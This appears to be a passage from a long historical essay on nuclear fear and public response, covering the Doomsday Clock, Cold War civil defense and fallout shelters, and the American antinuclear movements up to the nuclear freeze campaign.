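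There is very little direct evidence of the Clock's effect. No experiment or survey appears to have measured what people believe or do after they hear about a new setting. The closest is a 2025 study in which Samuel Justin Sinclair and David Silbersweig, of the American hospital network Mass General Brigham, compared the Clock's settings with national death rates. When the hands were closer to midnight, more Americans died of suicide, accidents, Alzheimer's disease, and alcohol and drug use, but fewer died of cancer, HIV and diabetes. The Clock presumably did not cause the fall in cancer deaths. Its hands have moved gradually toward midnight for three decades, so they will correlate with almost anything else that rose or fell steadily over the same period. National death rates also cannot show whether the people who died had ever heard of the Clock, and Sinclair himself calls the work a first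 step.

A cruder test is to compare the Clock's history with that of protest. If the Clock moved people to act, protest should have been strongest when the hands were closest to midnight. They stood at two minutes from 1953 to 1956, while the first disarmament movement faded. American magazines covered nuclear topics heavily from 1961 to 1963, when the Clock stood at a comparatively distant seven minutes or more. In the early 1980s the hands did move forward as the marches grew. But disarmament groups had begun to revive in 1975, when the Clock stood at nine minutes, and the same missiles and speeches alarmed both the protesters and the Bulletin. Since 2020 the Clock has been closer to midnight than at any time in the Cold War, without antinuclear marches on nearly the scale of the 1980s. A large effect would show in this record, though a small one could easily go unnoticed.

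The Clock is much better at getting attention. The arms control expert Joseph Cirincione says in 404 Media's *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight. Does Anyone Care?* (2026) that it is probably the most cited measure of nuclear risk in the world. Bell reports growing traffic on the Bulletin's website and asks whether a plain statement by scientists would reach as many people, which it surely wouldn't. But some of those visitors were already worried, and visiting a website takes much less commitment than joining a campaign.

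Critics also suspect that a clock always near midnight wears people out. The 404 Media reporter, who had watched the announcements for a decade, felt "numb and cynical" about them. Cirincione fears that so close to midnight "the metric loses its power," and wonders what a move from 89 seconds to 75 would mean, though he thinks it would be foolish to give the symbol up. Their worries are reasonable, but both have followed the Clock far more closely than most people, and the wider public may not share their weariness. Fatigue also differs from fatalism, because someone can lose interest in the Clock without believing that nothing will help, and a fatalist may still follow it closely.

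The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2019 Clock Statement* (2019), published when the hands stayed at two minutes to midnight, raised a similar worry. It warned that a "new abnormal" could lull citizens into "anomie and political paralysis." The Bulletin blamed the state of the world for this, not the Clock.

Research on climate messages offers some indirect evidence. In an experiment described in Scientific American, gloomy messages made people more willing to share information about climate change, but had no effect on their beliefs or their support for climate policies. According to an account of the same study on Resilience, the messages also made people less likely than a neutral control group to put effort into helping the environment. By contrast, the meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues found no such backfiring. One possible reason for the difference is that a fear appeal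 normally recommends a precaution, while a gloomy message may not suggest anything to do. If the Clock works like the climate messages, its announcements will spread widely but have little other effect.

### Turning the hands back

The Clock can also run backward, and the Bulletin stresses this. "The clock has turned back before," Bell says. "And it can again." In its history of the settings, the Bulletin puts the 1988 move under the heading "Protests Yield Progress" and credits public opposition in Western Europe with inspiring the INF Treaty. Anyone who accepts that account has a reason to reject fatalism, since it implies that ordinary people made the world safer.

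People's beliefs about who is responsible for the end of the world seem to be connected with what they will do about it. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a study of such beliefs, which according to DW included six pilot studies with 2,079 people and a main study with 1,409. Those who thought the end was in God's hands were less willing to take costly action against global risks. This is a correlation, and these believers may differ from other people in many ways. But it suggests that a warning that blames human decisions is less likely than a prophecy to encourage resignation, even if both put the end equally near.

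The Clock is less helpful about what an ordinary person should do. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sliding further down a slippery nuclear slope* (2026), the board lists steps governments could take to help move the hands back. It says the United States and Russia should keep to the limits of New START, their last treaty on long-range weapons, and open new negotiations. All nuclear powers should set up channels for managing crises and refrain from explosive tests. The main statement has only one sentence for citizens, which tells them to insist that their leaders act, although the Bulletin elsewhere suggests learning about the threats, discussing them and lobbying representatives. In terms of Witte's model, the Clock conveys a strong sense of threat but a weak sense of efficacy.

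The encouraging examples are also getting old. The minute gained in 2010 was gone by 2012, and hardly anyone under 35, the age group that makes up half of the Bulletin's audience, has lived through any other move away from midnight. LADbible's *Doomsday Clock Experts Explain How We Can Turn The Clock Back* reports that the physicist Robert Socolow told a webinar on the Clock that growing discouragement worried him most. A simple experiment could test whether hearing about the reversals makes people more likely to act. Researchers could give some people a story about the 85 seconds and others the same story with an account of how the hands moved back in 1988, then count a month later how many in each group had written to a representative or joined an organization.

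## Civil defense and official assurances that nuclear war could be survived

The Doomsday Clock warns of a catastrophe but gives ordinary people little to do about it. Through civil defense, meaning plans to protect civilians in war with shelters, evacuation and instruction, governments told people that a nuclear attack might come and that they could survive it if they prepared. Witte's model recommends this combination of a threat and a remedy, so civil defense should have moved people to act where the Clock did not. Most Americans came to approve of shelters, but very few built one, and some of the people civil defense stirred most were its opponents.

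### Drills, panic and refusal

When the United States set up its Federal Civil Defense Administration in 1951, planners feared panic almost as much as the bomb. Val Peterson, who soon ran the agency, published a magazine article in 1953 titled "Panic: The Ultimate Weapon?" The planners worried that fleeing or helpless survivors could ruin a country that the bombs had only damaged. They hoped that people who had practiced a simple routine would stay calm.

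In 1952, schools began teaching children to drop and cover their heads when they saw a flash, using the film *Duck and Cover*, in which a cartoon turtle named Bert pulls into his shell. The advice made some sense for the bombs of the time, though later audiences laughed at it. Two miles from an explosion, the flash arrives several seconds before the blast, and flying glass is less likely to hurt a child who is already under a desk. The advice was useless close to the explosion and did not deal with fallout.

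In 1951 Gallup asked Americans how safe they would feel in their own community in an atomic war, and half said unsafe while 42 percent said safe. From 1951 to 1953, Congress gave civil defense about a tenth of the money President Truman requested, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fear of Fallout*.

The hydrogen bomb made cities look indefensible, so planners turned to evacuation. On a September afternoon in 1955, more than 100,000 people left the center of Portland, Oregon, in under an hour, according to Trench Art's *How a Hipster City Planned to Survive Nuclear Armageddon*. Officials across the country took this as proof that evacuation could work. But missiles cut the warning time to minutes, and by 1963 Portland had become the first American city to reject the national program.

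The government also held a yearly national drill, Operation Alert, from 1954 to 1961. Sirens sounded, officials estimated the deaths from an imagined attack, and in New York the law required people on the street to take cover. On June 15, 1955, Dorothy Day of the Catholic Worker movement, the pacifist A. J. Muste and about two dozen others stayed on the benches outside City Hall, and the police arrested them. They called the drill a pretense because they believed nothing could protect a city from nuclear weapons. A handful of pacifists repeated the protest each year, and some went to jail.

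In 1960 two young mothers, Mary Sharmat and Janice Smith, helped bring hundreds of people to the park, many with small children. About 2,000 came in 1961, and the government then dropped the drill. The protests probably contributed to that decision, though missiles had also made the exercise look outdated. The drill had changed little since 1955, so changes to it cannot explain why the protest grew. The campaign against nuclear tests had grown in the meantime, and the organizers were now recruiting parents as well as committed pacifists.

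### Kennedy and the family shelter

By 1961 officials had settled on the more modest aim of saving people outside the blast area from fallout. In a message to Congress that spring, preserved in Footage Farm's *Speech, President Kennedy* (1961), President Kennedy warned that civil defense would not be cheap and could not guarantee protection from blast.

Kennedy's next speech on the subject, the televised *Report on the Berlin Crisis* (1961), reached far more people. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was threatening to end Western rights in Berlin, and on July 25 Kennedy announced a military buildup. He also asked for $207 million for civil defense, mainly to find shelter space in existing buildings and stock it with food and water, and promised to tell every citizen "what steps he can take without delay to protect his family."

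That promise turned into a campaign for private shelters. Bishop's history *The Struggle to Sell Survival* describes how federal housing officials backed loans for them and civil defense offices worked with the makers of concrete, lumber and steel. In September *Life* magazine ran a special issue on shelters, with a letter from Kennedy and the claim that 97 of every 100 people could be saved. According to The Saturday Evening Post's *Why Fallout Shelters Never Caught On*, the military writer Hanson Baldwin called claims that fallout protection alone could save more than 90 percent "utter hokum."

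Kennedy meant to calm people, but he alarmed them. Callers jammed the lines of civil defense offices. The administration rushed out a booklet in response to what Boyer calls a deluge of panicky requests, and eventually distributed 35 million copies. One Chicago manufacturer told *Time* that his best salesmen "are named Khrushchev and Kennedy." Almost anyone who had not been thinking about nuclear war would conclude from advice on surviving one that their president thought it possible.

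### Shutting out the neighbors

People who built private shelters had to consider what they would do if their neighbors tried to get in. In August 1961 *Time* quoted a suburban Chicagoan who planned to mount a machine gun at the hatch. A Jesuit priest, L. C. McHugh, appalled other clergymen by arguing in the magazine *America* that a father could rightly use force against people trying to break in. An episode of *The Twilight Zone*, described by CBS News' *Almanac*, showed neighbors turning on one another after a false alarm.

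The public expected trouble too. In December 1961 Berlo, Bettinghaus and colleagues (1963), in *The Fallout Protection Booklet*, interviewed 3,514 people by telephone in eight American cities. They found that 59 percent thought a shelter owner would have to defend it against neighbors trying to get in. (The cities were not a national sample, though the answers resembled those in national polls.)

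The people who built shelters sounded much less hostile. Levine and Modell (1964), in *The American Public and the Fallout-Shelter Issue*, reported on interviews held in early 1963 in nine northeastern communities, including interviews at 76 homes whose owners said they had a shelter. Most owners expected to let in as many neighbors as they could, and only a small minority approved of using force. Owners tended to be well-off, well-educated and active in local affairs, unlike the armed loners of later survivalist legend. Their neighbors were mostly indifferent. The owners' answers may overstate their generosity, because they were not facing an actual emergency and by 1963 it had become embarrassing to give a less generous answer.

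The quarrel still damaged the policy. Over Thanksgiving in 1961, Kennedy's adviser Arthur Schlesinger Jr. warned him that shelter ownership had "turned ugly," Bishop reports. Critics also pointed out that renters and the poor could not buy shelters. The administration shifted to public shelters, offering money to schools and hospitals that would build them, and within half a year it had largely given up on family shelters.

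### How many people built one

Shelters were hard to count because some owners kept theirs secret and others counted a corner of the basement as one. In *Orientations Toward Community and Private Shelter Systems*, Mast (1967) reviewed years of surveys for the Office of Civil Defense.

| Source | Who or what | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Berlo and colleagues | Eight cities, December 1961 | 1.4% had a home shelter and another 7% had plans for one |
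| Bishop, from *Consumer Reports* | National sales, 1961–62 | About 200,000 kits, fewer than one per 250 households |
| Levine and Modell | National sample, early 1963 | 12% had prepared in some way, very few by building a shelter |
| Mast | Repeated surveys up to 1967 | At most 3.5% reported a home shelter |

The true share was probably nearer the bottom of this range. Levine and Modell's interviewers asked about 76 shelters, of which only half met the official structural standards and 13 had a ventilator. Cheaper precautions were more popular. A Gallup poll reported in TIME's *Civil Defense* found that one family in five had made some preparation, usually storing food.

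Surveys suggest that people could believe shelters would help others while seeing no way to protect themselves. Three quarters of those whom Berlo and colleagues interviewed thought a shelter would give people beyond the blast at least some chance of escaping serious radiation sickness. But 70 percent expected bombs to fall on their own community, and 64 percent thought they could do nothing at present to protect themselves from fallout if that happened. These answers complicate the usual explanation, which is disbelief. Design Observer's *Better Homes Bunkers* says polls showed that Americans had no faith in shelters and that many were fatalistic. The surveys did find fatalism, with 35 percent agreeing that the end of the world was up to God and that man could not protect himself.

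Cost was also a major obstacle. Two thirds thought shelters cost more than most families could afford, and three quarters would have accepted a free one from the government. A kit from Kelsey-Hayes, the company featured in *Life*, cost $725. Bishop describes a Michigan lumber dealer who displayed one for eight weeks, drew more than 2,000 visitors and sold a single shelter. Some visitors accused him of profiteering and warmongering. By the start of 1963, about 600 shelter companies had gone bankrupt.

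Berlo and colleagues found that people who thought war likely were no more inclined to plan a shelter than people who thought it unlikely. Among those who thought they could do something about fallout, 15 percent had plans, against 4 percent of the others. This fits theories in which people's response to fear depends partly on whether they think they can protect themselves, and it counts against the idea that a stronger belief in doom is enough to make people act. But Berlo and colleagues point out that the belief in protection may not have come first, because people who look into shelters may persuade themselves that shelters work.

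Levine and Modell give fear a larger role. In their survey, worried people were more likely to favor shelters, and those still thinking of building one were more pessimistic about war than those who had dropped the idea. Perhaps fear led people to approve of shelters and consider building one, while money, a suitable house and some belief that a shelter would work determined who acted.

### Evacuation and "enough shovels"

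Interest in civil defense faded after 1963, along with interest in nuclear weapons generally. In 1980 Congress told the government to make nuclear war more survivable and to plan to relocate part of the population, according to the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. In 1982, under President Reagan, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) proposed a seven-year civil defense program costing $4.2 billion.

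Its central idea was crisis relocation. If war seemed near, people would leave likely targets over several days and shelter from fallout in rural communities. The plan required days of warning, moving traffic, and Soviet leaders who would not mistake the evacuation for preparations to attack. TIME's *Dig a Hole* reported that drivers in Washington with odd-numbered license plates were to wait while those with even numbers left, and that the Post Office would hand out emergency change-of-address cards.

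Thomas K. Jones, a deputy under secretary of defense, told Robert Scheer of the *Los Angeles Times* that Americans could survive a nuclear attack in holes covered with doors and about three feet of earth. "Everyone's going to make it if there are enough shovels to go around," he said. Jones at first did not appear when a Senate subcommittee summoned him. He later said his remarks had been misinterpreted, but Scheer had taped the interview, according to a New York Times obituary quoted in Truthdig's *Thomas K. Jones, Arms Negotiator Who Made the Derided 'Enough Shovels' Remark*.

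The public remembered Jones's remark about shovels, but it was part of a less ridiculous argument. He thought that without protection half the country would die and recovery would take a couple of generations, whereas Soviet methods of protecting people and industry could cut recovery to two to four years. There was no good evidence for the shorter estimate, and it may have been more dangerous than the shovel remark, because an official who believed it might think a nuclear war worth risking.

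Crisis relocation needed local governments to cooperate, and many did not. FEMA wanted plans for more than 3,000 areas but had approved fewer than 400 by late 1982, according to Facing South's *Duck and Cover* (1982). Cambridge, Massachusetts, led a group of cities and counties that rejected the plans as deceptive and unworkable, and taught residents about the effects of nuclear war instead. *A Blast from the Past* recounts that opponents in Becket, also in Massachusetts, founded the Becket League to Assist the Scorched and Terrified, or BLAST.

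### "Protect and Survive"

Britain cut back its civil defense in 1968, when it disbanded its volunteer Civil Defence Corps. In the 1970s officials prepared a booklet, *Protect and Survive*, which they planned to give every household only if war seemed close. Press and television reports made it notorious, and the government put it on sale in May 1980.

The instructions in the British government's booklet *Protect and Survive* were chilling to read in peacetime because they were so practical. Families were to stay at home, choose the room farthest from the outside walls and roof, and build an "inner refuge" there by leaning doors against a wall and covering them with bags of earth or sand. They needed food and water for 14 days. If someone died, the others should move the body to another room, cover it and attach a label.

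The historian E. P. Thompson answered with a pamphlet called *Protest and Survive*, in which he wrote that "protest is the only realistic form of civil defence." He was also replying to Michael Howard, another historian, who had written to *The Times* that Britain's nuclear deterrent would not be credible without civil defense. Thompson agreed that civil defense served to make the deterrent credible, and condemned it for that reason. He argued that governments could fight a nuclear war, or threaten one convincingly, only if they first got their people used to the idea.

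Like the government, Thompson described a threat and offered a remedy, but his remedy was collective political action. The pamphlet became one of the best-known texts of a movement whose marches soon drew hundreds of thousands of people. Many British councils declared themselves nuclear-free zones, and in 1982 the government called off a national civil defense exercise, Hard Rock, after a number of councils refused to take part.

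### Could civil defense have saved lives?

The case for civil defense depends on how quickly fallout weakens. Its radiation drops roughly tenfold for every sevenfold increase in time since the explosion, so the level at one hour falls to a tenth after seven hours, a hundredth after two days and a thousandth after two weeks.

A dose of about 450 rads in a short time kills half of the people exposed to it. If fallout reached a town an hour after an explosion and initially delivered 1,000 rads an hour, someone who stayed outdoors for two weeks would receive about 3,400 rads and die. A shelter that let in a fortieth of the radiation, the American standard for much of the 1960s, would reduce this to about 86 rads, which would kill few healthy adults. Three feet of packed earth lets in only about a thousandth, so Jones was right that dirt could protect people from fallout.

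In a large war, millions of people might have been far enough from any target to survive the blast but still in the path of fallout. Preparing to save them did not mean wanting a war. Kennedy called shelters insurance, and Virgil Couch, a civil defense official quoted in Mental Floss' *The Brief, Terrifying Time Americans Went All In on Fallout Shelters*, compared them to smallpox vaccination. Richard Perle, the assistant secretary of defense who appeared before the senators in Jones's place, insisted that the government could prepare for an attack while doing all it could to prevent one. War might also start by accident, regardless of what the peace movement achieved.

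Officials also argued against fatalism. In a civil defense film described in the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *The Last Picture Show*, the narrator called hopelessness "the greatest danger" because people who expected the end of the world might lie down and die when they could have saved themselves. The warning was true for people outside the blast area.

Critics replied that people who survived two weeks in a hole would come out to burned cities, few doctors and little food. They added that a fallout shelter was no help against blast or fire. Nobody could say how many survivors would live through the following year. As the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Debating Doomsday* observes, both sides had to rely on the same ambiguous scientific literature, and they tended to find in it what they already believed.

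The other objection was that civil defense made war seem acceptable. *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'* (Overpeck, 2012) takes up Edward Schiappa's idea that officials "domesticated" nuclear war by talking about doors, workbenches and other household objects. In Dissent's *The Lie of "Crisis Relocation"*, a critic tied the evacuation plans to what he saw as a provocative nuclear strategy. Even a program that would fail could tempt leaders to take risks if they thought it would work. FEMA's director, Louis Giuffrida, told Congress that civil defense made the United States harder to blackmail, which implies that it was supposed to make the country firmer in a crisis.

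Kennedy showed no sign in October 1962 of thinking that shelters made war bearable, and there were too few of them to justify thinking so. Only 16 percent of the people Berlo and colleagues interviewed agreed with the critics that shelters for everyone would make war more likely. The critics' argument is stronger as a warning about what a large, trusted program might have done than as a description of the small one that existed.

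### Calm, indifference or protest

There is little sign that civil defense calmed the country. In early 1963, Levine and Modell found that 71 percent of townspeople thought the United States could defend itself against a missile attack, a figure they called startling. But most of these people trusted deterrence or existing defenses, and about half the townspeople were still anxious about an attack. Expectations of personal survival fell in later decades, despite official assurances.

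Evidence of indifference is much easier to find. Only 10 percent of Levine and Modell's respondents had recently talked about shelters, and just three people named them among the problems facing their town. Kennedy noticed the same pattern, telling reporters in July 1962, "When the skies are clear, no one is interested," according to Realtime1960s' *President Kennedy Pushes Fallout Shelters*. The inattention theory predicts this indifference without assuming that anyone was numb.

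Reassurance did help to recruit some protesters. Levine and Modell found that the better informed people were about nuclear matters, the less they favored shelters. Reading and viewing more about the subject went with more support for shelters among poorer and less educated people, but less among the better-off. Mast likewise found a small core of opponents among educated big-city professionals who held strong views on war and peace. Official assurances could therefore comfort people who trusted the government but insult those who already distrusted it.

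Civil defense also gave organizers a badly needed way for people to act near home on a remote subject. A citizen could refuse to leave a park bench during a drill, and a town council could vote down an evacuation plan. But civil defense did not start the American movement of the 1980s. Overpeck dates the renewed efforts of groups seeking a nuclear freeze to shortly after Reagan's inauguration in January 1981, a year before newspapers printed the remark about shovels.

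These refusals are much better documented than the reasons for everyone else's silence. The letters in civil defense archives come from people angry or frightened enough to write, and salesmen remembered the customers who shouted at them. Households that threw away the booklet and built nothing left no record of why. When Levine and Modell asked people who had never seriously thought of building a shelter, only a third said they opposed the program. The others lacked money or suitable property, or did not expect an attack soon.

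## The American movement, from the atomic scientists to the nuclear freeze

American protest against nuclear weapons came in three waves: the atomic scientists' campaign, a second wave that included the parents who stayed in the park during New York's civil defense drills, and the nuclear freeze. In each wave, organizers told the public that nuclear weapons threatened everyone's life and asked for a particular agreement with the Soviet Union. The warnings were fairly similar but the results differed, so comparing the waves may show what mattered besides fear.

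### The scientists' campaign of fear

Many of the scientists who had built the atomic bomb expected other countries to have one within a few years. In 1946 they supported a plan that a group under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had drawn up for the State Department. Under the plan, an international authority would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. If a government seized a plant, everyone else would know what it intended long before it had a weapon.

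The scientists frightened people on purpose to win support for the plan. Boyer (1998), in *Fallout*, quotes a letter in which the office manager of the Atomic Scientists of Chicago advised a speaker to "scare them a little, and incidentally give them some scientific background." The chemist Harold Urey began a January 1946 magazine article, "I write this to frighten you." In 1947 *Reader's Digest* described an imaginary attack that left 389,101 New Yorkers dead or missing, some crushed in the panic. The scientists' own appeals always ended with a call for international control.

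Some contemporaries thought this was a mistake. The critic Lewis Mumford expected people to stop listening: "The louder they shout to us, the more inaudible their voices become." Lilienthal, whose plan the campaign was meant to promote, worried instead about hysteria, and said in 1947 that fear was an unreliable ally.

The campaign did not paralyze everyone. Thousands of people studied the plan, debated it and wrote to Congress, which in 1946 put atomic energy under civilian control. But international control needed the consent of the Soviet Union, which was working on its own bomb and rejected the version of the plan that the United States presented at the United Nations. By 1947 many of the scientists were exhausted and had begun to withdraw from politics.

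Boyer argues that the fear the scientists had stirred up later helped drive the arms race. In January 1950, a few months after the first Soviet test, President Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb, and the public overwhelmingly supported him. People had learned from the scientists how terrible the bomb was, and most concluded that they would be safest if their country had more and bigger ones. Rabinowitch, the *Bulletin*'s editor, had come to much the same view as Boyer by January 1951. He wrote that the campaign had left Americans "half-educated," because they understood the bomb's power but not the need for diplomacy. He also wrote that scientists trying to frighten people into rationality had "frightened many into abject fear or blind hatred."

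Rabinowitch was criticizing his own work, which makes him a more credible witness than most, but he could not know how people would have felt without the campaign. Hiroshima had frightened them before any scientist wrote an article, and by 1950 they also had a Soviet bomb to fear. Boyer himself mentions Soviet policy and the anticommunist mood as causes. To support his argument, he would have to show that the people who heard the most from the scientists were the most in favor of the hydrogen bomb, and he doesn't. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that frightened people want protection and that, once the treaty was out of reach, the government's remedy was the only one left.

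### Fallout and the test ban

The second wave had a more tangible grievance, which was fallout from nuclear tests. Strontium-90 from the tests behaves chemically like calcium, so it passed from grass to milk and from milk into children's bones. Parents could picture contaminated milk more easily than a nuclear war. Ending the tests would also help them directly, even if the nuclear powers never gave up any weapons.

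SANE announced itself in November 1957 with a large advertisement in *The New York Times*. A later one showed the pediatrician Benjamin Spock frowning at a little girl above the words "Dr. Spock Is Worried." In May 1960 thousands came to a SANE rally at Madison Square Garden, and 5,000 then marched to the United Nations.

The movement kept growing through new groups even as its leading organization, SANE, split. In 1960 Senator Thomas Dodd accused SANE of harboring communists. SANE responded by barring communists from membership and revoking the charter of its New York committee, which led several directors to resign and its student branch to break away. Meanwhile, Women Strike for Peace, founded in 1961, soon drew 50,000 women to demonstrations in sixty cities, and in February 1962 some 5,000 students went to Washington to lobby and march.

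According to Boyer, opposition to testing weakened whenever tension between the superpowers rose, and surged when it eased. If fear of war had driven the opposition, the pattern should have been the reverse. Perhaps a crisis made people more afraid of the Russians, and so less willing to give up anything that might deter them. "Nuclear fear" covers both the fear of one's own government's weapons and the fear of lacking them, and only the first leads people to join peace marches.

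### Why the movement collapsed after 1963

After the 1963 treaty, the movement quickly collapsed. The Student Peace Union's conventions had drawn hundreds of delegates, but only twenty-five came in the spring of 1964, and the group disbanded.

The public grew apathetic about nuclear weapons even as arsenals grew. The physicist Bernard Feld called the treaty an "ecological blessing" but "an arms-control disaster," because it let the arms race continue out of sight. By later estimates, the Soviet stockpile grew from about 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 30,000 in 1980. The American stockpile peaked in the later 1960s and then shrank somewhat, but American missiles became more accurate. Boyer's five causes of the apathy are all reasons why people might not have noticed or minded, but they did not all begin at the same time.

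| Boyer's cause | How it calmed people or distracted them | When it took hold |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent progress | Treaties suggested that governments had the problem in hand | 1963 |
| Loss of immediacy | Underground tests gave newspapers and television little to show | 1963 |
| The "peaceful atom" | Officials promised cheap power and medical wonders | Mid-1960s |
| Reassuring strategy | Experts said that deterrence would keep the peace | Later 1960s |
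| Vietnam and the New Left | A war that was killing people now took priority over one that might | Mostly from 1965 |

Only the first two causes came early enough to explain the collapse of 1963 and 1964. The other three probably prolonged the quiet. (The war did draw off a few activists sooner. A student disarmament group at the University of Wisconsin dropped the nuclear issue in the fall of 1963 to organize a rally about Vietnam.)

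Boyer writes that the New Left, the student radicals of the 1960s, did little about the bomb, though they often said they had grown up in its shadow. Their main organization, Students for a Democratic Society, thought the technocrats running the country were rational enough to avoid a nuclear war, and that their smaller wars were the real problem. When it sent organizers into poor neighborhoods, they found that residents cared much more about garbage collection than the arms race. These activists were neither numb nor helpless, since they protested constantly about other things.

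The growth of the arsenals shows that more weapons are not enough to produce a protest movement. It doesn't prove that people were deceiving themselves, since some of the calm was reasonable, as Boyer grants.

### One simple demand

In December 1979 Randall Forsberg, a defense researcher, spoke to a coalition of antinuclear groups called Mobilization for Survival. The main groups behind it already wanted the United States to unilaterally stop making and deploying nuclear weapons. As Wittner recounts in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg told them that if they demanded the same of both superpowers, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you." In April 1980 she and three peace groups published her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race," asking the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, and so open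 the way to deep cuts.

Because the freeze was mutual, people who feared the Soviet Union could support it as easily as people who feared the bomb. In Common Dreams' *Framing Matters*, a protester who had gone to jail for demonstrating at a weapons laboratory writes that he thought at the time the campaign cared more about halting the arms race than about abolishing the weapons. Thirty years later, he saw its modesty as a strength because it turned a utopian goal into something two governments could do.

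There was also a technical reason to stop then. Suppose that each side has 1,000 missiles in underground silos, and that destroying a silo takes two warheads. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires everything will destroy only 500 silos and have no missiles left. If every missile carries ten, as the planned American MX was designed to, 200 missiles can destroy all 1,000 silos, and the attacker keeps 800. (The example leaves out submarines, which were much harder to find.) A country that fears such an attack may decide to launch its missiles as soon as its sensors report one, so a false alarm could start a war. *The Nuclear Freeze* (Feiveson and von Hippel, 1983) quotes President Carter's 1980 warning that the Soviet Union might respond to new American weapons in this way. A freeze would not have removed existing warheads, but would have kept both sides from deploying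 more weapons of this kind.

### From town meetings to Congress

Forsberg and her colleagues planned to win over peace groups first, then churches and other large organizations, then the general public, and only then enter electoral politics. But supporters in western Massachusetts put the freeze on the ballot in November 1980, and it passed in 59 of 62 towns on the day the country elected Ronald Reagan. The campaign set up its headquarters in St. Louis, far from the usual centers of peace activism, to appeal to the political mainstream.

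The freeze campaign then spread through existing institutions, so a supporter could bring a resolution to a town meeting, a union local or a parish council without first building an organization. Nearly every major religious body except the fundamentalist denominations endorsed the freeze. Churches had meeting halls and moral authority, and their support made the freeze harder to dismiss as a radical cause. In 1983 the Catholic bishops issued a pastoral letter that accepted deterrence only under strict conditions and called for a halt to new weapons.

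| Date | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 1980 | Ballots in western Massachusetts | Passed in 59 of 62 towns |
| March 1982 | Vermont town meetings | Passed in 159 of 180 |
| June 12, 1982 | Rally in New York | Estimates from just over 500,000 people to about a million |
| August 1982 | House of Representatives | Rejected, 204 to 202 |
| September and November 1982 | Ballots in 10 states, Washington, D.C., and 37 cities and counties | Passed in 9 states and all but three of the localities |
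| May 1983 | House of Representatives | Passed, 278 to 149 |
| October 1983 | Senate | Rejected, 58 to 40 |

Wittner puts the New York crowd at nearly a million, Boyer at over 500,000, and Common Dreams' *The Nuclear Freeze Campaign Prevented an Apocalypse, So Can the Climate Movement* (2015) at 750,000 to a million. Any of these figures would make it one of the largest demonstrations in American history up to then, but the lowest would not put it far ahead of the biggest marches against the Vietnam War. People also exaggerate the ballot figures. The places that voted on the freeze in 1982 held about a third of the American electorate, but less than a third voted on it because many people stayed home. Of the states that voted, only Arizona rejected it. Reagan spoke against it in California, where it passed with about 52 percent of the vote.

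The House vote was less of a victory than it looked. To pass the resolution, its sponsors accepted an amendment that could end the freeze if arms reductions did not follow. Later that month the House voted to release money for the MX missile, and some members who had just voted for the freeze supported the release. In December 1982 Congress had held up money to produce the missile, a defeat for Reagan that *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983) credited to the freeze movement. Members of Congress gave up little by voting for the freeze, because the resolution could not bind the president.

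### Schell's "The Fate of the Earth"

Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth*, the book most closely associated with the movement, called for far more than a freeze. It appeared in *The New Yorker* in February 1982 and as a book that spring. Schell described what a large nuclear war would do to people and to the natural systems they depend on. He admitted that no one could know whether such a war would kill everyone, but he argued that extinction would be worse than the deaths of everyone alive, since it would also prevent all future generations from being born. He thought this loss had no limit, so people had no right to gamble on it and must treat the mere possibility of extinction as seriously as a certainty.

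The argument explains why a small chance of extinction matters, but not what to do about it. Supporters of deterrence could accept every step and still say disarmament would make war more likely. Schell thought deterrence would remain a gamble as long as sovereign states could threaten each other with nuclear weapons. He wanted to abolish the weapons and replace the system of sovereign states with some other way of settling disputes. Critics found this hopelessly utopian, and he said he was leaving the details to others.

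Schell therefore presented readers with an enormous threat and a remedy they could do almost nothing to bring about. Witte's model predicts that many of them would have turned away from the subject. But they could also join a campaign that was already active in their town and had a more modest goal. No study seems to have separated the book's effect from that of other events in 1982. The book cannot have started the movement, because the Massachusetts towns had voted more than a year before it appeared.

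### What changed around 1980

Hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles had existed for decades by 1980, so they cannot explain why the freeze movement grew when it did. Most of the conditions that Boyer thinks had kept people calm had changed. The Senate had not ratified SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range weapons, which ended the appearance of progress. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant had damaged the image of peaceful nuclear energy. The Vietnam War was over. Strategists who had promised that nobody could win a nuclear war gave way to officials who spoke of prevailing in one, and Reagan's first secretary of state, Alexander Haig, talked about firing a nuclear warning shot. The one condition that had not changed was that nuclear tests were out of sight, so activists in the 1980s evidently did not need anything like the fallout of the 1950s to spur them.

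The sociologist David Meyer thinks these political changes explain the movement's timing. In his view, a few activists are always trying to interest the public in nuclear weapons, and they usually fail. He argues in *How to Save the World* that they succeed when experts and politicians disagree about policy and the losers look for allies outside government. Under Reagan, supporters of arms control had lost much of their influence in Washington. They could bring expertise and respectability to the movement and reach a large public through it. The atomic scientists of 1945 had also appealed to the public from inside the weapons program.

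Others emphasize fear. Common Dreams' 2015 article says that fear drove the initial surge "in no small part." In a ZNetwork essay, a supporter of the freeze compares hearing Reagan say "limited nuclear war" to hearing from a stalker one had thought was dead. The writer responded by reading everything available about nuclear weapons. Such accounts come only from people whom fear did not paralyze.

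The early 1980s cannot settle the disagreement, because the same speeches frightened the public and drove experts into opposition. Earlier periods help a little. During the Korean War many Americans feared an atomic attack, but critics of the bomb risked being called disloyal and there was hardly any movement. In the late 1960s fear was not widespread, but experts fought publicly over a proposed antiballistic missile system, which the Senate only narrowly approved in 1969. Some residents protested against having the missiles near their cities, but Boyer finds that the debate mostly stayed among specialists. Neither period produced much protest. Two episodes are not many, but they suggest that the freeze needed both widespread fear and a political opening.

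Meyer's theory also has a weakness that he acknowledges. In *Protest and Political Opportunities* (Meyer, 2004), he quotes a warning he had helped to write, that the idea of political opportunity could become "a sponge" that absorbs everything in a movement's surroundings. In McAdam's history of the civil rights movement, activists mobilized as the government became more favorable to them, whereas freeze activists mobilized as it became less favorable. If both changes count as political opportunities, a historian can find one before almost any protest. Meyer reports that the relatively few studies comparing the theory with its rivals have had mixed results.

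### The case against the freeze

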